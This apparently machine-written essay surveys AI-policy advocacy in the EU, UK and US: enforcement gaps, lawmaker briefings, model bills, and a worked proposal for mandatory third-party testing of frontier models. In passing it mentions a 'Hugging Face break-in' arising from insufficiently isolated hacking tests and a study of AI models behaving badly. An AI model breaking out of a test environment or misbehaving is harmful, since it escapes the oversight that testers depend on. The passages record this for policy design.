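The EU has been slow to put its law into effect, while Britain has the experts but hasn't decided to legislate. When Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, the British institute got access by asking. The AI Office had no access and could not yet use its legal powers to get it. Since August the office has been able to demand access to a model, but its safety team is less than half the size of the institute's technical staff. The two could help each other, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

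The EU passed a law covering frontier models and Britain did not, even though many more veto players have to agree to an EU law than to a British one. A British prime minister who could pass a law can still choose not to. Timing also helped the EU. When ChatGPT arrived, EU negotiators could add frontier models to a bill that most of them already wanted to pass, while British ministers had no such bill.

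In the EU, passing a law did not guarantee quick enforcement, and in the UK, building an expert institute did not lead to a law. The two cases show that neither is sufficient, which matters for Americans who think that 60 Senate votes or a bigger testing centre would solve the problem. Votes and experts are still important, because the AI Office would have nothing to enforce without the Act, and British ministers would know much less about Mythos without the institute.

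The cases also can't show which obstacle is more common or harder to remove. The EU and the UK differ in many ways besides their laws and experts, including the size of their markets and how much they depend on Washington. The two cases aren't independent either, because British ministers can watch the EU's difficulties and decide to wait. The EU and the UK also deal with the same few companies and the same American president, so one threat from Trump could slow EU enforcement and a British bill at once.

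The next year should provide better evidence. If the AI Office gets its 38 extra posts and still only asks questions, staffing was probably not its main limit. If Burnham gets his compact and still introduces no bill, the lack of an international agreement was not what kept Britain from legislating.

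## How advisers turn research into proposals officials can use

In September 2026, two months before Andy Burnham announced his plan for a Manchester Compact, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to ask him to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also asked him to back a bill banning superintelligence in Britain. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, as Stan reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI, whose staff had been briefing parliamentarians for almost two years, published the letter.

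Other people who advise lawmakers on AI have written about what worked for them. They can describe things that surveys and experiments miss, such as the reasons a Senate office gives for not sponsoring a bill. But most are promoting their own methods, and some are also raising money.

### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing parliamentarians across the UK for ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so their offices rarely had anyone with time to research AI.

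At first ControlAI looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. That was slow, and writing to people without an introduction worked better than expected. García Martínez followed up repeatedly and asked at the end of each meeting which colleagues might be interested. The 45-minute briefings avoided jargon and used points that a politician could repeat, because anyone who supported the campaign would have to explain that support to constituents. About 80% of the pitch stayed the same between meetings, and the rest was for trying out new arguments.

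At the end of each briefing, ControlAI asked the parliamentarian to support a public statement that acknowledged concern about AI causing human extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. About one in three supported it. García Martínez trusts this figure more than compliments, since politicians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time.

ControlAI (2026) reports that the group, with fewer than 15 staff, had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026. More than 110 UK lawmakers supported its campaign, including about half of those it had briefed there. The group also credits its work with leading to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The same post invites donors to get in touch.

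It is hard to tell how much the briefings achieved. A politician who agrees to a 45-minute meeting with a group called ControlAI is probably more worried about AI than most. Suppose 25 of every 100 politicians who accepted a meeting would have signed after reading a one-page email. If 33 sign after a briefing, the briefings added only eight. The rise in the share who signed, from a third to a half, could reflect a better pitch, but AI was also in the news more, and it is easier to sign a statement that 100 colleagues have already signed.

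ControlAI could test whether its briefings lead lawmakers to raise superintelligence in Parliament by choosing at random which lawmakers to brief in the spring and which in the autumn. Over the summer, it could use the official record of debates to count how many in each group raised the subject. This would be a better measure than signatures, because speaking takes more effort than signing.

The campaign has been better at getting attention than at changing policy. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill to ban superintelligence under a procedure that lets backbenchers make a short case for a new law. The government said the bill was not the right approach. In October Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use a Commons debate to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems (Mansfield 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). Burnham's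 compact partly matches the letter's request for an international agreement, but he was already presenting Britain as a broker when the letter arrived, and he has not proposed a ban.

### Writing the text before anyone asks for it

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, wrote model legislation, a complete bill that a legislator can introduce or adapt. In meetings about the bill, people often asked which Cabinet department would run the new office it proposed. CAIP's staff hadn't settled this, so they studied how the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments were organised and talked to people at NIST. They learned that NIST, which doesn't regulate companies, did not want to house any enforcement of AI safety rules. CAIP decided that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in December 2024.

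Reading more papers would probably not have revealed this, because the academic literature rarely records what an agency is willing to do. A bill has to specify who will enforce a rule, while a paper can leave that to "the government". Even with a finished text, CAIP did not get its bill through Congress, and it later failed to get funding. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued for this kind of work in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts, one of which he acknowledges was partly a fundraiser.

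James Newport's competition for the Swift Centre gave entrants forecasts on five subjects, including AI agents, jobs and autonomous weapons, and a four-page template based on the advice that officials send to political leaders. Entrants had to present options to a particular leader and recommend one. Judges with experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy graded the 29 entries, and Newport planned to take the best ones to decision-makers. The number of entries shows that people can write in this format, but it doesn't show whether officials use the advice.

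Newport thinks every policy proposal depends on two predictions, one about what will happen without it and one about how much it would change that. Most reports state neither. In an invented example, a report that stated both might say, "We put the chance of an AI agent shutting down a hospital network by 2028 at 10%. This measure would cut it to 8% and cost £5 million." An official who thought 10% was far too high would then know which estimate to dispute.

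Advisers can make a proposal specific without drafting a bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* divides the work among "finders", who notice a dangerous ability in a model, "coordinators", who sort the reports and pass them on, and "defenders", who can act on the threat. It includes a budget, a staff estimate and a home for the new office. Congress's own lawyers could turn that into legal language for an interested member.

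Many policymakers and analysts use commercial language models to interpret and even score AI bills, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). The results vary with the model and the wording of the question. An adviser could ask several models to summarise a draft before sending it, and rewrite any passage they get wrong. The paper's own tool scores how much a proposal emphasises each of five goals, such as national security or civil rights, but doesn't judge whether the proposal would work.

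### Two advisers' experience in the Senate

Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, went to Washington on a fellowship in 2023 to advise Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes writing one bill from scratch. The bill would have set up a national strategy and a public campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do.

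Kelly's office wanted a Republican to lead the bill with him, ideally one on the Commerce Committee, which would handle it. One office objected that Kelly was not on the committee. Another was focused on a different AI topic. A third asked, "Can you make it cost $0?" Somebody else might cosponsor the bill but didn't want to lead it. Eventually Mike Rounds of South Dakota agreed, and the two senators introduced it in July 2024.

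The bill did not pass before that Congress ended. In May 2025, Kelly, Rounds and two other senators introduced a new version that combined it with a similar bill. The new version kept the public campaign but dropped the national strategy and provided no money for the rest. Two months later, the committee had still not acted on it.

The replies that Wagstaff lists were about committee seats, money and other commitments, not about whether the campaign would teach consumers anything, even though hardly anyone had a reason to oppose the bill. An adviser can find out most of these things before starting to write, by checking who sits on the relevant committee and what they are already working on.

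Wagstaff recommends a one-page brief, delivered in person if possible. A brief is more useful if it specifies the kind of action requested, because Congress can investigate a problem, pass a law, oversee an agency or provide money. A member who can't get a bill passed might still request a report from the Government Accountability Office.

Researchers can also answer the government's requests for comments. Wagstaff (2026) reports in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* that the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan but only 350 on its plan for AI research and development. Comments on the research plan therefore had far less competition, although the Action Plan probably mattered more. Wagstaff also says that Congress is "hungry for technical expertise" and that the fellowship programme had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings.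 Since fellows cost an office little or nothing, these openings are weaker evidence of demand than a willingness to pay for permanent staff would be.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist, advised the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, she argues that AI is already regulated, since many laws apply to it whether or not they mention it. For example, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending requires a bank to explain why it refused someone a loan. Booth thinks this effectively rules out using deep learning for these decisions, because nobody can properly explain how such systems reach a result.

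Starting from existing law also makes it easier to find small gaps. Banks buy cloud computing and AI models from technology companies. Five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine and regulate these suppliers, but the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgages, can't. Booth proposes giving it the same power. This would take an act of Congress, but the proposal names the agency and the power it lacks, and a staffer can copy the wording from the laws that cover those five regulators.

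Booth goes further in a talk described in Bay Area Science's *Musings on AI Policy from a Former U.S. Senate Staffer*, calling consumer protection laws a first defence for AI safety. They are probably a good defence against a faulty product, but they are less suited to the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve a product on sale.

### Making one recommendation usable

Suppose a staffer on the Senate Commerce Committee has read that Congress should "require independent testing of frontier models" and asks an adviser what that would involve. One possible answer is below. Figures marked as illustrative are invented.

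The staffer will first want to know which office would be responsible. The federal testing centre, CAISSI, has the expertise, but it belongs to NIST, which told CAIP it didn't want to enforce safety rules. CAISSI could instead write the test methods, and a new Office of Frontier Testing elsewhere in the Commerce Department could license private testers and enforce the rule.

The office needs a statute to give it legal authority to demand access to models and documents, because the department's agreements with developers are voluntary. If Congress doesn't have the votes to pass one, the department could ask developers to accept an outside tester under their existing agreements. That would be weaker, but an official could start on it without Congress.

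To define which developers are covered, the adviser can borrow the main test in California's law, which applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies already have to work out whether they meet it. A rich start-up with no sales would not meet this test, so the draft also covers any developer that spends more than $500 million a year on computing (an illustrative figure). The office could update the thresholds each year.

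The draft requires a test when a company releases a new model. An update counts as new if it adds more than a quarter to the training compute (an illustrative figure) or if the company's own tests find a new dangerous ability, so a routine security fix doesn't require another test. A rule tied only to release would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. The draft therefore also requires an outside check before a company tests how well a covered model can hack, to confirm that the test is properly cut off from the internet.

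The developer gives 45 days' notice of a release (an illustrative figure). The office has 15 days to assign a tester, who then has 30 days to examine the model, the same period as in President Trump's voluntary scheme. The duty starts a year after the law passes (also illustrative) because the office first has to hire staff and license testers.

Staffing depends on how many models developers release and when. If eight developers each release three models a year, there are 24 models to test. With five testers working four weeks on each, the tests would take 480 weeks of work a year, enough for about 11 full-time testers working 45 weeks each. But if four companies released models in the same month, the work would require 20 testers at once. Developers would pay for the tests through a common fund, so that no tester depends on pleasing a client.

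The office itself would need 25 staff. At $195,000 each, the average salary IFP recommends for the testing centre, their salaries would total $4.9 million. Adding 40% for benefits and overheads brings that to $6.8 million, and $3 million of computing for spot checks brings the total to about $10 million a year. All of these figures except the salary are illustrative. Congress now gives CAISI about the same amount for all its work, so the bill has to provide new money.

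Companies will worry about their secrets, so testers would work on the developer's premises, take no copy of the model away, and be barred from working for a competitor for a year afterwards (illustrative). They would see the model both with and without its safeguards. The office would get the full report and publish a summary within 60 days (illustrative), leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Publication should be a legal duty, so that the office can't stop publishing, as the testing centre did.

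A developer that releases an untested model, obstructs a tester or gives false information would face a penalty of up to an illustrative 1% of annual revenue. The maximum would be $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and $200 million for one with $20 billion. The draft has no penalty for a bad test result, because experts haven't agreed on a pass mark. Instead, a developer would have to publish what it plans to do about any serious finding.

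The most likely objection is that testing would slow American companies down and help China. The rule limits the delay by letting the developer release the model after 45 days, even if the tester hasn't finished, and do its own final testing in the meantime. However, this means a company could release a model that did very badly on the tests. Letting the office block the release would prevent that, but would turn the rule into licensing.

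The recommendation might now read:

> Congress should create an Office of Frontier Testing in the Commerce Department, with 25 staff and $10 million a year. Large developers would give it 45 days' notice before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The office would choose a licensed tester, paid from fees on developers, who would have 30 days to examine the model. The developer could then release it, but would have to publish its response to any serious finding. An outside tester would also check that any hacking test is isolated. A developer that released an untested model or misled a tester would face a penalty of up to 1% of its annual revenue.

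This fits easily on the one page that Wagstaff recommends. It won't win over a senator who opposes any mandatory rule, but a staffer can see what it would cost, who would object and which parts to trade away. The staffer would probably ask next whether it overrides state laws, so the adviser should have an answer ready.

### Drafts, research or political will

Newport and CAIP both think too few researchers write proposals in a form officials could adopt. But in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, argues that governments and companies already know of many useful precautions and don't apply them. One is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to get hold of a dangerous pathogen. He also cites SaferAI's ratings of AI companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 35% and one that copied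 every good practice in the industry would have scored 59%.

He thinks the reason is that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He counts 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three who push for safety even when doing so harms their own interests. Yet US AI governance employs the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and only 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He would like equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. With the same total staff, about 73 researchers would have to become advocates to make the numbers equal, and about 138 to reach three advocates per researcher.

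Both sources of this argument have an interest in it. The CeSIA head warns readers that he has "skin in this game", because his think tank does this kind of advocacy. CAIP compiled the staff count from public websites and LinkedIn, largely by job title, but someone with the title of researcher may spend half the week briefing officials. Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show in which job an additional person would be more useful.

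His figures on awareness also depend on the method. A keyword search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance found only one that used the word "takeover". A reader then had an AI model review the submissions and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. The CeSIA head agreed that the keyword had been too narrow, though he still found that fewer than 1% explicitly discussed extinction or human disempowerment.

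The case for more research is that many of the rules governments might adopt wouldn't work yet. *Position* (2024), a paper on what AI governance needs from technical researchers, calls targeted research "urgently needed" to put existing regulatory proposals into effect. It warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could fail to make AI safer while burdening researchers and protecting large companies from competition. SaferAI's score of 59% for the industry's best practices combined also supports this case, because the practices needed to earn the remaining marks still have to be developed.

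The CeSIA head replies that applying today's precautions is how people would discover that they aren't enough. Like Casper and colleagues' case for process rules, this argument is strongest for measures that produce information. He also accepts that some research helps create political will, and says he uses one study of AI models behaving badly in all his presentations to policymakers.

The worked example suggests that different proposals lack different things. A few days of drafting could specify the office, the deadlines and the fines. Drafting could not produce a pass mark for dangerous abilities, so the example doesn't have one, and neither drafting nor a pass mark would win 60 votes in the Senate. Advisers can work out what a proposal lacks by imagining that the right official has just said yes. If there is nothing to sign, it needs drafting. If there is something to sign but nobody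 could carry it out, it needs research or staff. If everything is ready but the official would still say no, it needs political will.

Congress had dozens of AI bills by September 2026, so it wasn't short of text in general. AI models also make drafting much easier, and more bills compete for the same staffers' time. The AI search that Wagstaff shows audiences returned 155 bills in July 2025 and 351 in February 2026. The head of CeSIA similarly expects AI to speed up research much more than agreement among people. Political will therefore looks like a more lasting problem than drafting.

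Judging advocacy by "minds moved" can mislead, because it matters whose minds they are. ControlAI has more than 110 British supporters, but the decision on a bill still rests mainly with a prime minister who doesn't support it. Scott Wiener's first bill in California failed because the governor didn't sign it.

### Whether to name extinction risk

Advisers also disagree about what to say to lawmakers. ControlAI openly names human extinction as a risk. A third of the lawmakers it briefed supported its strongly worded statement, although people had told its staff at the start that lawmakers never would.

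García Martínez starts the briefing with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called for making extinction risk from AI a global priority. An unknown adviser who simply asserts the risk has to prove it on the spot. With the statement, the parliamentarian reads down the list of names, and the conversation moves to why these people are worried. Some reply that the executives are just advertising their products. García Martínez answers that independent scientists and former employees, some of whom risked losing a lot of money, have said the same.

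Other advisers look for measures that officials already have a reason to want. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives three examples in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Governments could support technologies that reduce the danger, such as faster vaccine development. They could get better at monitoring AI, which also helps them spot economic opportunities. And they could prepare for AI-related crises that any government would want to survive, such as attacks on power or water systems.

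Whittlestone insists that such a measure must really serve the other goal, and warns against promoting safety policies under false pretences. An adviser could check this by asking whether the official would feel misled on learning the main reason for the proposal. A minister who funds vaccine research to prevent ordinary pandemics still gets that benefit if the adviser's main concern is AI, but a minister who is told that a licensing scheme will help start-ups probably won't get the benefit they were promised.

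A UK workshop described in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) lends some support to the second approach. Its 13 participants included five university researchers and four people from regulators. They discussed why the AI safety community had been so influential, pointing to the new national AI safety institutes and the international summits. The paper gives three reasons: the community offered numbers, which policymakers prefer; recommended practical steps, such as having people try to break a model's safeguards; and proposed additions to existing rules rather than sweeping new ones.

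This list is plausible, but the workshop was mainly about how people interact with AI, and nobody tested the explanation. The paper's example of persuasive numbers is the testing done by the UK's AI Safety Institute, but that testing came after the government created the institute, so it can't be the reason the government did so. Rishi Sunak credited his meeting with the heads of AI companies. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that existing public fascination with existential risk may have helped. Frank talk about the danger may have made officials willing to listen, and they may then have accepted modest proposals.

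Modest proposals can also mislead officials about the problem. After Anthropic released its Mythos model, the CeSIA head found that ministers' advisers took cyberattacks more seriously, but their concern went no further. He thinks that if the people who adopt a recommendation don't understand its purpose, nobody will defend it when it becomes inconvenient. The American testing centre may be an example. It survived a change of president by becoming "pro-innovation", which counts in favour of Whittlestone's approach, but it later stopped publishing its research.

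He admits that his own organisation, CeSIA, hasn't always been frank. It once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now regrets. In another case, about ten groups didn't name any risks in a joint submission to an international consultation because they feared senior officials would stop reading. Most of these groups had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. CeSIA spent two weeks considering whether to sign, then sent its own version.

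In practice the two camps overlap. The CeSIA head thinks holding back in a first meeting can make sense if the recommendation doesn't depend on catastrophic risk. Whittlestone wants some people to argue openly for AI safety, others to work on measures that are possible now, and others to prepare proposals for when political interest returns. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis and about what organisations should say in public documents, which every kind of official can read.

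The available evidence can't settle which approach works better, partly because each has been judged by a different result. ControlAI counts people who sign a statement about extinction, which favours talking about extinction. The workshop counted institutes and summits, which governments could create without accepting that AI might kill everyone. Neither count shows what the same officials would have done after hearing the other pitch.

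In a fair trial, researchers would propose the same measure to every lawmaker, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents. Half the lawmakers, chosen at random, would hear about extinction first, and the other half would hear only about cyberattacks and crisis planning. The researchers would then count how many in each group asked for draft text or put a question to a minister. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. A trial of that size would have a margin of error of at most about 12 percentage points. It could miss a small advantage but would probably detect one as large as the rise in ControlAI's success rate, from one in three to one in two.
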